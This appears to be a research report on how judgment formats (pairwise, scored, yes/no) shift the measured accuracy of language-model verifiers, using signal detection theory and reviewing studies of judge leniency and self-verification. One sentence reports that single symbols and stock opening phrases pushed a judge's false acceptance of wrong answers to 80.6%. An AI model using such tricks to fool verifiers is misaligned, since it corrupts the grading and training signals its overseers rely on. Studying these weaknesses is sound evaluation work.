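# Pairwise, Scored and Yes/No Judgments in Measuring How Well Language Models Verify Answers

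## What does each judgment format ask, and what number does it produce?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers to questions, and people increasingly use them to check answers too. A model that checks answers, whether its own or another model's, is called a judge or verifier. Developers use judges to grade answers on benchmarks, to supply the reward signal when training other models, and to pick the best of several attempts at a problem.

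Three judgment formats are common. The judge can say whether one answer is correct (a yes/no check), give one answer a number (an absolute score), or pick the better of two answers to the same problem (a pairwise comparison). Yes/no checks and absolute scores are both called pointwise formats because the judge looks at one answer at a time. The same model, judging the same answers, can get a different accuracy in each format.

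People measure this accuracy mainly to learn whether models check answers better than they produce them. If they do, a model can improve on its first attempt by making many attempts and keeping the ones it judges good, and its judgments can serve as a training signal for harder problems. Researchers have defined the gap between the two abilities in several incompatible ways.

### Preference and correctness

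Measuring a judge's accuracy requires an answer key, which can be based on either human preference or correctness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used human preference. People read two chatbot replies and voted for one, and the judge was assessed on how often it voted the same way. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The paper also reports a small test of correctness on ten maths questions, in which GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials, even though the questions were elementary and it could solve them when asked separately. With a reference solution in the prompt, it failed in 3 of 20.

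So a judge can prefer the same kinds of answers people do and still be bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) supports this. It found that judges' preferences closely but imperfectly match human ones, but correlate only weakly with results on benchmarks that have fixed answers.

The other kind of key is objective correctness. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) sampled several GPT-4o answers to each of many hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and kept 350 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. They did not use human votes because crowd workers tend to favour longer or more plausible-sounding answers on questions this hard. This report is also concerned with correctness, but preference studies are still useful where they change only the judgment format, since two equal scores make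 a tie under either key.

### One problem, four answers

Suppose a model makes four attempts to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. The correct answer is 33. An imaginary judge looks at each attempt separately, first giving a yes/no verdict and then a score from 1 to 10.

| Attempt | Working | Result | Yes/no verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 25 multiples of 4, plus 16 of 6, minus the 8 multiples of 12 | 33 | Correct | 9 |
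| B (right) | 4 such numbers in each block of twelve, 8 blocks up to 96, then 100 itself | 33 | Correct | 7 |
| C (wrong) | 25 plus 16, minus the 4 multiples of 24 | 37 | Correct | 7 |
| D (wrong) | 25 plus 16, overlap forgotten | 41 | Incorrect | 3 |

The yes/no prompt contains the problem, one attempt, and an instruction to explain whether the attempt is correct and end with the word Correct or Incorrect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave much the same instruction to 15 models. The judge in the table is right about A, B and D, so its accuracy is 75%. That accuracy depends on two rates. The hit rate is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, here two out of two. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, here one out of two. Papers also call the hit rate the true positive rate, recall or sensitivity. The term "sensitivity" can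 cause confusion because in signal detection theory it means how well a judge's evidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Whether 75% is good depends on the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would reach. On these four attempts, flipping a coin averages 50%, and accepting everything also scores 50%. If three of the four attempts had been right, accepting everything would have scored 75%. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by averaging the hit rate with the share of wrong answers rejected, which they call balanced accuracy. Accepting everything scores 50% on this measure, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. They also drew eight answers per problem from each model, four right and four wrong where the model had produced enough of both.

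F1, which Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Before You Judge*, lacks that protection. It is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of accepted answers that are correct. The judge in the table gets an F1 of 80%, while accepting all four attempts would get 67%. On a set where nine answers in ten are correct, accepting every answer would get about 95%. Lin and colleagues found that their results depended more on the mix of correct and incorrect answers than on whether the judge could solve the question itself.

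Balanced accuracy can also fall below the 50% chance level. Zhou and colleagues saw this on hard multiple-choice questions and traced it to judges that first solve the problem and then accept whatever matches their own result. If each question has three options and the judge always solves it wrongly, the judge rejects every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is near 25%.

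### From scores to accuracies

An absolute score can be turned into an accuracy only with a rule for what counts as correct. One rule is to count a score as correct when it matches an expert's mark. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 solutions by high-school students against a step-by-step rubric. No model gave the expert's exact mark more than 38% of the time, while a second human marker did so 82% of the time on a subset. This test is demanding, and its results are not obviously comparable with yes/no accuracy, because a judge can miss every mark by a point and still rank the solutions correctly.

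Another rule is to count every score at or above a threshold as "correct". With a threshold of 7, the scores in the table reproduce the yes/no verdicts exactly. Raising the threshold to 8 leaves only A accepted. The hit rate falls to 50% and the false acceptance rate falls to zero, but accuracy is still 75%, so a lenient judge and a strict one can have the same accuracy.

The researcher can also compare the scores and count the higher-scored answer as the judge's choice, which gives a derived preference. Four attempts make six pairs, four of which contain one right and one wrong answer: A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. The judge scores the right answer higher in three of these and ties on B–C. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives half a point for a tie, which makes the accuracy 87.5%. Counting the tie as an error gives 75%, and dropping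 it gives 100%.

Ties are common enough that how they are counted matters a great deal. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score chatbot replies from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. In a set of 7,000 pairs, 59.8% were tied. The preferences derived from the scores agreed with reference quality scores on 75.2% of the untied pairs, but counting each tie as half an agreement gave 60.5% across all pairs. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), many models gave every reply the same score, so all their pairs were ties and their agreement was exactly zero, on a statistic where guessing also gives zero. Models that did vary their scores could do better with separate scores than with direct comparison. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B, judging coherence, reached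 0.353 with separate scores and 0.245 with direct comparison. Across all the models, neither format was consistently better.

The half-point rule also leads to the AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. On a single problem it equals the accuracy of the derived preferences, here 0.875. The two can differ when the answers come from several problems. Suppose a second, harder problem gets 5 for both of its right answers and 4 for both of its wrong ones. Within problems the judge scores 7.5 out of 8 pairs, or 94%, but pooling all eight answers gives an AUC of 0.84, because the right answers to the hard problem score lower than wrong answer C to the easy one. Real judges' scores also vary between problems. In Landesberg's main data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts and 26%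 was between answers to the same prompt.

### Two answers side by side

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a problem and two attempts, then names the better or the correct one. Some researchers allow a tie and some forbid it. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, have the judge score each of the two from 1 to 10, the same scale they use for single answers, so the formats differ mainly in whether the judge sees an answer alone or beside another. Judges often favor whichever answer comes first (or second), so researchers usually run each pair in both orders.

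Suppose the imaginary judge picks the right answer in both orders for A–C, A–D and B–D, but on B–C picks whichever comes first. It has made seven correct choices out of eight, so its order-averaged accuracy is 87.5%. If a pair counts only when the judge gets it right in both orders, its order-consistent accuracy is 75%. The judge gave B and C the same score, but when it compares them as a pair, its verdict changes with the order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found something similar in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. When the models scored the two responses separately, the scores differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but in pairwise comparisons the models still picked winners, and their choices were often unstable.

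The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. Tan and colleagues require the verdicts from both orders to agree, though one may be a tie, and they treat 50% as random guessing. That is correct for a judge that guesses a favourite in each pair and keeps it when the order is swapped. A judge that chose between the two answers at random each time would be right in both orders in only 25% of pairs, and one that chose at random among first, second and tie would pass a third of them. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt, which Tan and colleagues call no better than guessing, but this is well above the 25% expected from choosing between the answers at random each time.

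Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, that pairwise choices often differ from preferences derived from scores: a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees them together. A judge may also prefer the first answer to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third, so its choices don't form a ranking.

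That is awkward for best-of-n selection, in which a model samples n answers to a problem and the system keeps the one the judge ranks highest. With the scores in the table, the system keeps A, which is right, while a random pick would be right half the time. Only the top of the ranking counts, so if C had also scored 9, the system would have had to choose at random between a right answer and a wrong one, and would have lost its advantage over a random pick. In Landesberg's best-of-4 test, the top score was shared 99% of the time, and the judge found the best reply for 31.6% of prompts, against 25% for random picking. Pairwise selection takes more calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes six calls for four answers and 120 for sixteen, so Singh and colleagues run a tournament that skips most of the pairs. Pairwise comparison is impossible when there is only one answer to judge, as when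 a judge must approve each step of a running system (the setting of *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026)).

### What a pair gives away

When a pairwise question has one right and one wrong answer, the judge can use the fact that exactly one is correct, which a yes/no check does not provide. Suppose the judge cannot follow B's counting in blocks of twelve but notices that D counted 12, 24 and so on twice. It can choose B over D because D is wrong, but if it is shown only B, it has to decide whether B's own argument holds.

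Some prompts state that one answer is correct, and others only ask which is better. If the judge has to choose, both wordings affect its accuracy in much the same way, because it gets full marks for picking the less bad answer even if it would reject both when checking them separately. Lin and colleagues object to pairs for this reason. They argue that the judge is solving a multiple-choice problem, which may obscure its real ability to judge, so they used single answers instead. A forced choice also leaves the judge no correct reply when both answers are wrong, as with C and D, while yes/no checks let it reject both.

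A format can therefore change a measured accuracy in two different ways. First, it can change the number while the judge's evidence about each answer stays the same. In the example, the same scores of 9, 7, 7 and 3 gave 75% with a threshold, 87.5% as derived preferences and a correct pick in best-of-4. This also happens with real models. A model assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one down, and researchers normally keep only the most probable score. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged all the scores, weighted by probability, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of preference pairs rose from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

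The format can also change the evidence itself. With D in view, the judge may detect an overlap it missed when reading C alone, or be influenced by which answer is longer. Many comparisons of formats mix this effect with that of changing the reply. Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare his 7,000 pairs directly, and ties dropped from 59.8% to 3.9%. Among the 3,662 pairs that tied under separate scoring but had different reference scores, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. He takes this mostly as a sign that the judge could already distinguish the answers but its coarse scores hid the difference. He may well be right, but the pairwise prompt changed both the reply the judge had to give and the text it read.

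## How far can the format alone move a judge's accuracy?

Signal detection theory shows how much the format can affect a judge's accuracy when the judge's evidence about each answer stays the same. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) considered observers looking for light signals against a uniform light background, and predicted the data from both "yes-no" and "forced-choice" experiments. In a two-alternative forced-choice experiment, the observer has to say which of two stimuli contains the signal. A judge has the same task when it picks the correct answer from a pair with one right and one wrong. The usual reference for the theory is a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets.

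### Evidence and thresholds

The theory divides a judgment into two processes, which a chapter from the US National Academies calls sensory and decisional. The observer turns the stimulus into an internal impression, then decides what to report. When a language model reads an answer, the theory represents the model's evidence that the answer is correct as a single number. This number tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the two groups overlap because some wrong answers look convincing and some right ones look odd. In a yes/no check, the judge accepts an answer if this number exceeds the judge's threshold.

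In the simplest version, the evidence for wrong answers follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evidence for right answers follows the same curve moved up by d′, the judge's sensitivity. With the threshold at k, the two rates are:

- hit rate: H = Φ(d′ − k)
- false acceptance rate: F = Φ(−k)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. If z is the inverse of Φ, then z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k, and subtracting one from the other removes k:

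d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The two rates also determine the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one. For example, a judge that accepts 69.1% of right answers and 30.9% of wrong ones has d′ = 1 and c = 0. A judge that accepts 50% of right answers and 15.9% of wrong ones also has d′ = 1, but its c is 0.5 and its balanced accuracy is 67.1%, compared with 69.1% for the first judge.

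Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied these formulas to language models deciding whether to use a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The two models separated the cases about equally well but had different thresholds. Dong and colleagues also pushed a model's internal activations in one direction, then trained a copy of the model to imitate the result. In four models, this shifted the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity. Deciding whether to use a tool is not the same as checking an answer, but the experiment suggests that sensitivity and threshold can be separate in language models, as they are in the theory.

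### Why pairs give a higher number

On a set where half the answers are right, yes/no accuracy equals balanced accuracy:

½[H + (1 − F)] = ½[Φ(d′ − k) + Φ(k)]

Raising the threshold k slightly makes the judge reject more wrong answers, in proportion to the height of the wrong-answer curve at k, and more right answers, in proportion to the height of the right-answer curve there. Accuracy peaks where the two curves cross, at k = d′/2. At this threshold, the judge is called unbiased. It accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones at the same rate, so its accuracy is also that rate, **Φ(d′/2)**.

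Suppose a judge comparing a pair picks whichever answer has more evidence. It chooses correctly when the evidence for the right answer minus the evidence for the wrong one is above zero. This difference has mean d′. Each answer contributes a variance of 1, so if the two errors are independent, the difference has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The judge therefore chooses correctly with probability **Φ(d′/√2)**.

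| Sensitivity d′ | Yes/no accuracy, unbiased judge | Pairwise accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 63.8% | 3.9 points |
| 1 | 69.1% | 76.0% | 6.9 points |
| 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 8.0 points |
| 3 | 93.3% | 98.3% | 5.0 points |

The difference in accuracy between the pairwise and yes/no formats is largest near d′ = 1.7, at 8.3 points, and shrinks for very weak and very strong judges. It can exceed 8.3 points if the yes/no judge is too strict or too lenient, because a misplaced threshold lowers yes/no accuracy but doesn't affect which of two answers the judge picks.

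The judge does better in pairs, even with no more information about either answer, because a pair gives it two pieces of evidence for one decision. The gain is exactly what a yes/no judge would get from reading a single answer twice, if its errors on the two readings were independent. Averaging the readings would shrink the noise by a factor of √2 and raise yes/no accuracy from Φ(d′/2) to Φ(d′/√2).

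For an unbiased judge with d′ = 1, all 6.9 extra points come from pairs in which both answers get the same yes/no verdict. When it judges the answers separately, it accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one in 47.8% of pairs, does the opposite in 9.5%, and gives both the same verdict in the remaining 42.7%. Counting each tie as half correct gives 69.1%, the same as its yes/no accuracy. When the verdicts differ, comparing the evidence always leads to the same choice as comparing the verdicts. When the verdicts are the same, comparing the evidence finds the right answer about 66% of the time instead of 50%.

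### Pairwise accuracy and the area under the curve

The formulas above assume normal distributions, but a more general result does not. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a judge's hit rate against its false acceptance rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lenient. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, credit a 1964 paper by Green with proving that the area under this curve (AUC) equals the proportion correct of an unbiased observer in a two-alternative forced choice.

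The proof starts by setting the threshold at the level of evidence for a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hit rate is then the probability that a random right answer has more evidence than this wrong one. Each wrong answer takes up an equal share of the horizontal axis, so the area under the curve is the average of these hit rates over all wrong answers. This average is the probability that a random right answer has more evidence than a random wrong one. Ties appear as sloping segments of the curve, which give them half credit.

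We can check this with the imaginary judge from the counting problem, which scored the right attempts 9 and 7 and the wrong ones 7 and 3. As the threshold falls, its curve goes straight up from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), slopes up to (0.5, 1), then runs flat to (1, 1). The area under it is 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875, the same as the 87.5% from counting the pairs.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which language model judges can easily violate:

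- The judge has to get the same evidence from an answer in a pair as it would from that answer alone.
- It has to choose the answer with more evidence, with no preference for the first or second position. Micheyl and Dai (2008), in *A general area theorem for the same–different paradigm*, include this in their statement of the theorem by specifying an "unbiased observer".
- The pairs have to combine right and wrong answers in the same way as the area does, so accuracy on pairs from the same problem need not match an AUC pooled over problems.

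Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) note in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* that yes/no tasks are especially prone to response bias, and that researchers consider its effects minimal in two-alternative tasks if the presentation order is random and balanced. But they are writing about people, and language models can have strong position preferences.

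Calculating the AUC also requires the whole curve, and a yes/no experiment normally gives only one point on it. Estimating the rest requires an assumption about how the judge's evidence is distributed. Suppose an unbiased judge is right on 69.1% of yes/no checks. If its evidence follows normal distributions, its pairwise accuracy is 76.0%. With logistic distributions, which look similar but have heavier tails, it is 74.8%. With rectangular distributions, where evidence is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range, it is 81.0%.

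Psychologists have long wanted a measure that avoids this choice. In 1964, Pollack and Norman proposed estimating the area from a single point, using triangles drawn around it, and the measure became popular under the name A′. Macmillan and Creelman found 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited A′ or a related measure of bias. In a sample of 40, 28 applied one of these measures to data, and 89% of those gave its supposed lack of assumptions as the reason. Macmillan and Creelman show that A′ does carry assumptions, because it behaves as though the evidence followed a roughly logistic distribution when accuracy is low and a roughly rectangular one when accuracy is high. Treating balanced accuracy as a measure of sensitivity that does not depend on the threshold also implicitly assumes rectangular distributions.

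The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread for right and wrong answers. This may well be false for judges, because an answer can be wrong in many ways. Suppose evidence for wrong answers has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while evidence for right answers has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. The formula then gives d′ = 1.5 with the threshold at 0, 1.0 with the threshold at 1, and 0.5 with the threshold at 2, although the judge's true AUC is 0.75 throughout. Macmillan and Creelman note that early hearing experiments often fitted a constant d′, but that some fitted normal distributions with unequal variances instead.

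### When scores shift from problem to problem

So far, we have assumed the same scale of evidence for every problem. If scores shift between problems, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard problem, a judge using a single threshold accepts too many answers to some problems and too few to others.

Suppose each problem shifts the evidence for all its answers by a random amount with variance 1, the same as the noise on each answer, and that d′ = 1 within each problem. Three ways of measuring the same judge now give three different results:

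- **Yes/no with one threshold.** The variances of the shift and the noise add up to 2, so accuracy is Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8%.
- **AUC pooled over problems.** Two answers from different problems each have a variance of 2, so their difference has a variance of 4, and the area is Φ(1/2) = 69.1%.
- **Pairs from the same problem.** Both answers have the same shift, which cancels when the judge compares them. Accuracy is Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, as before.

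The yes/no judge is 12 points less accurate than the pairwise judge, compared with 7 points when problems did not shift its scores. Adjusting its threshold for each problem's shift would bring its accuracy back to 69.1%, but that requires knowing how much the problem shifted the evidence. In a pair, the other answer provides this information.

The effect may be larger in real judges. In Landesberg's data, the variance in scores between prompts was nearly three times the variance within them. These data only suggest a plausible size, because they concern the quality of chatbot replies, and some of the variance between prompts could come from prompts that actually get better replies.

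| Measure at d′ = 1 | No shift between problems | Shift as variable as the noise | Shift in Landesberg's proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no accuracy, one threshold | 69.1% | 63.8% | 59.3% |
| AUC pooled over problems | 76.0% | 69.1% | 63.0% |
| Pairwise accuracy, same problem | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

These figures assume that every problem has equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If hard problems have more wrong answers, the shift carries information that can help the yes/no judge. For example, three of four answers to an easy problem might be right, but only one of four answers to a hard problem. A judge that can tell easy problems from hard ones, but not right answers from wrong ones, could accept every answer to the easy problem and reject every answer to the hard one. It would get 75% on yes/no checks but only 50% on pairs from the same problem. A fair comparison of formats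 therefore requires using the same answers in both, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each problem.

### When pairs give no advantage

Pairs help in the normal model because the evidence has many levels and a yes/no verdict has only two. A judge could instead either recognise whether an answer is correct or have no idea.

Suppose this judge recognises 40% of right answers as right and 40% of wrong answers as wrong, and guesses on the rest. Its yes/no accuracy is then 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70%. In a pair, it has to guess only when it recognises neither answer, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs. It guesses correctly in half of these, so its pairwise accuracy is 64% + 18% = 82%. This 12-point advantage is larger than in the normal model at the same yes/no accuracy, because recognising one answer is enough to decide a pair.

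Now suppose the judge recognises only wrong answers, again 40% of the time, and accepts everything else. A judge that looks for mistakes and approves any answer in which it finds none would behave roughly this way. It accepts all the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones, so its yes/no accuracy is 70%. In a pair, it spots the wrong answer 40% of the time and guesses correctly in half of the remaining 60%. This also gives 70%, so the pairwise format doesn't raise its accuracy.

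More generally, if a judge's yes/no verdict already contains all the evidence it has, its derived preferences cannot do better than its verdicts. It picks the right answer when it accepts that one and rejects the other, and it guesses when it gives both the same verdict. Its accuracy on pairs is therefore:

H(1 − F) + ½[HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)] = ½[H + (1 − F)]

The right-hand side is its balanced accuracy. This result does not apply to the judge that recognises both kinds of answer, because that judge has three internal states (sure the answer is right, sure it is wrong, and unsure). The yes/no verdict reduces these to two.

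Derived preferences can even do worse than yes/no checks if the highest scores go to wrong answers. Say a judge gives every right answer a 7, half of the wrong answers a 3, and the other half, which are very polished, a 9. With a threshold of 5, it is right 75% of the time. In pairs, each right answer beats the wrong answers that scored 3 and loses to the polished ones, so the judge is right only 50% of the time. This can't happen if a higher score always means an answer is at least as likely to be right and the pairs come from the same pool of answers as the yes/no checks.

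Experiments are needed to determine which model fits language model judges. According to the National Academies chapter, an all-or-nothing model with a high threshold dominated the study of human detection until the 1950s, and researchers abandoned it partly because it predicts straight ROC curves, while measured ones are bowed. Wang and colleagues got a gain by averaging over all possible scores, which suggests that language model judges often have finer evidence than their written replies convey.

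Dong and colleagues found something closer to a step than a smooth increase. They asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a rule to compute how much the tool would help or harm. In 19 of 21 models, the share of "yes" replies jumped significantly between actions that made things slightly worse and actions that made no difference. The share was flat on either side of the jump, and no model said "yes" reliably more often to very helpful actions than to slightly helpful ones. The models may still have had graded evidence but ignored how much the tool helped, since the correct reply depended only on whether it helped. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume a smooth scale of evidence without measuring the ROC curve.

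### Separating the arithmetic from a change in judgment

Derived preferences make it possible to divide the difference between the formats into two parts:

pairwise accuracy − yes/no accuracy = (derived-preference accuracy − yes/no accuracy) + (pairwise accuracy − derived-preference accuracy)

The difference in accuracy between derived preferences and yes/no checks comes mostly from how accuracy is calculated, because the judge reads one answer at a time in both. Derived preferences already use the fact that exactly one answer is right, because the researcher picks a winner in every pair that does not tie. The difference between derived preferences and pairwise comparisons shows how much seeing both answers helps or hurts the judge.

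Suppose a judge gets 69% on yes/no checks, 76% on preferences derived from those checks and 72% on pairwise comparisons. The arithmetic of deriving preferences adds 7 points. Seeing both answers together then lowers accuracy by 4, perhaps because the other answer distracts the judge or because the judge favours one position. The 3-point gap between the yes/no and pairwise results therefore doesn't show that comparing answers helped the judge.

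The division depends on the quality of the derived preferences. Asking for a score from 1 to 10 instead of a verdict can change how the judge reasons, and that change would be counted in the arithmetic part. To avoid this, a researcher can keep the yes/no prompt and use the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct" as the score. This works less well when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because it may then assign nearly all the probability to one word.

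Coarse scores distort the other part because they produce ties, and some of the apparent gain from pairwise judging may come only from breaking those ties, as Landesberg argued. Both formats should therefore handle ties the same way, either by allowing them and counting each as half a point, or by making the judge choose a winner. Both should also use the same pairs, and the pairwise results should be averaged over the two orders in which the answers can appear.

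In this framework, whether pairs "inflate" a judge's ability depends on how the result is interpreted. An unbiased judge with d′ = 1 picks the correct answer in 76% of pairs but labels only 69.1% of single answers correctly, and fewer if its scores shift between problems. Reading the 76% as the chance that the judge will label a single answer correctly therefore overestimates that chance. A similar mistake can inflate d′ itself, because treating "picks the first answer" as a yes/no verdict and applying the usual yes/no formula gives d′ = 1.41 for this judge, which is too high by a factor of √2.

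A forced choice can also give the judge credit for an answer it cannot assess. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in experiments where a signal appears in one of two places. A subject who is good at seeing the signal in one place can guess the second whenever they see nothing in the first, and so report signals they never detected. A judge uses the same strategy in the counting problem if it chooses B over D only because D has a mistake. The usual remedy in these experiments is to include trials with no signal and let the subject decline to choose. For judges, that means including pairs in which both answers are wrong and allowing the reply "neither".

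Testing a judge on pairs does not overstate how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones. If the conditions of the area theorem hold, the 76% accuracy on pairs equals the judge's AUC for answers to the same problem, and a correct calculation gives d′ = 1 from either format. Accuracy on pairs is also the relevant number when a system has to choose between one right and one wrong answer to the same problem. If the system has to approve answers one at a time, it will get the judge's yes/no accuracy instead.

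## What goes wrong when a judge sees one answer at a time?

A judge that sees one answer at a time has to decide how much evidence is enough and report that evidence on whatever scale the prompt allows. Both steps can lower its accuracy even when it has good evidence about which answers are right. A yes/no judge accepts too many or too few answers if its threshold is misplaced, and a scoring judge with a coarse scale gives the same number to answers it could tell apart.

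### A lenient judge and the mix of answers

An unbiased judge with d′ = 1 labels 69.1% of answers correctly. Suppose the same judge lowers its threshold by one unit, so it accepts answers on much less evidence. It now accepts 93.3% of right answers and 69.1% of wrong ones, and its balanced accuracy falls to 62.1%. Shown a right and a wrong answer together, it would still choose the right one 76.0% of the time. The lower threshold has doubled the difference between pairwise and single-answer accuracy, from 7 points to 14.

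If a set contains a share p of right answers, the judge's raw accuracy on it is:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

| Share of answers that are right | Lenient judge | Unbiased judge | Accepting everything | Best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.8% | 69.1% | 80% | 81.4% |
| 50% | 62.1% | 69.1% | 50% | 69.1% |
| 20% | 43.3% | 69.1% | 20% | 81.4% |

The lenient judge's accuracy falls from 81% to 43% although the judge itself has not changed. On the easy set, leniency helps the judge, which beats the unbiased judge by 12 points and comes within a point of the best accuracy any threshold could achieve. But accepting every answer unread would score 80% there, so the 81% is little evidence that the judge can check answers.

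Leniency also distorts a judge's grades. Suppose the judge grades two models, one that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 20% of the time. It would accept 88.5% of the first model's answers and 74.0% of the second's, so a 60-point difference in accuracy would look like 14.5 points.

### How lenient are real judges?

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Language models had also written the feedback, and human experts had labelled the output of six of those models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right 90.7% of the time, less than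 the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Its balanced accuracy would be 60.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 69% and a raw accuracy of about 82%. Under the equal-variance normal model, its d′ is about 1.1, the same as for the hypothetical judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. The two would separate valid from invalid feedback equally well but use different thresholds, even though Gemini's raw accuracy is nine points lower.

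Combining judges is one way to move the threshold. When Jain and colleagues rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges objected, they caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The gain is modest for 14 judges, perhaps because their errors overlap too much for voting to help more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the verifiers that developers use in training, cites a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

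The same review reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, a language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions, erred towards strictness, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones. However, the wrong answers in AceMath's test set were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. Leniency is therefore common but not universal, and it can be extreme. According to *Checking the Checkers*, single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

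Judges that give marks can also be lenient. Mao and colleagues examined 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points. In 26 cases, the model and the expert disagreed about how heavily to penalize a mistake, and the model often gave unearned partial credit. In another 20, the model was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

### Judging its own answers

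A model that checks its own work has a further difficulty, because it wrote the answer in the first place and presumably found it plausible. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. It had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, with d′ = 1.67 and c = −1.34. (The paper calls this threshold "conservative", but a judge that says yes so readily is lenient in the sense used here.)

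Gemma's raw accuracy as a judge is therefore about 82%, and its balanced accuracy is 65%. Under the normal model, an unbiased threshold would raise balanced accuracy to about 80%, and pairwise accuracy would be 88%. Those projections rest on a single point of the ROC curve and may well be too optimistic. Gemma's stated confidence when it first answered had an AUC of only 0.74, and the probabilities of the words in its answer had an AUC of 0.76. These signals are different from the evidence behind the yes/no verdict, but they give some reason to doubt the 88% figure.

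The leniency mattered when Kumaran and colleagues then asked Gemma to answer again. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected but only 27% of those it had accepted.

Gemma was much less lenient with wrong answers it had not written. Its d′ was 2.57 for the most plausible of these and 5.08 for unrelated ones, and c rose from −0.78 to −0.14. A model's threshold, measured this way, can therefore change with the wrong answers used, so a researcher cannot measure it once and correct for it everywhere.

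*Verification Mirage* (2026) finds the same weakness with better controls. It considered only wrong answers to questions about medical images, so every acceptance was a mistake. It found that every verifier was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, after adjusting for the dataset, which model had written the answer, and how readily each verifier accepts wrong answers in general. It suggests shared blind spots and a familiar style of answering as possible causes.

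More capable models still have this problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Among the 21 that had been trained to follow instructions, better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. One possible reason is that some strong models already check their work while solving, so the mistakes left in their answers are ones they have already failed to notice. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

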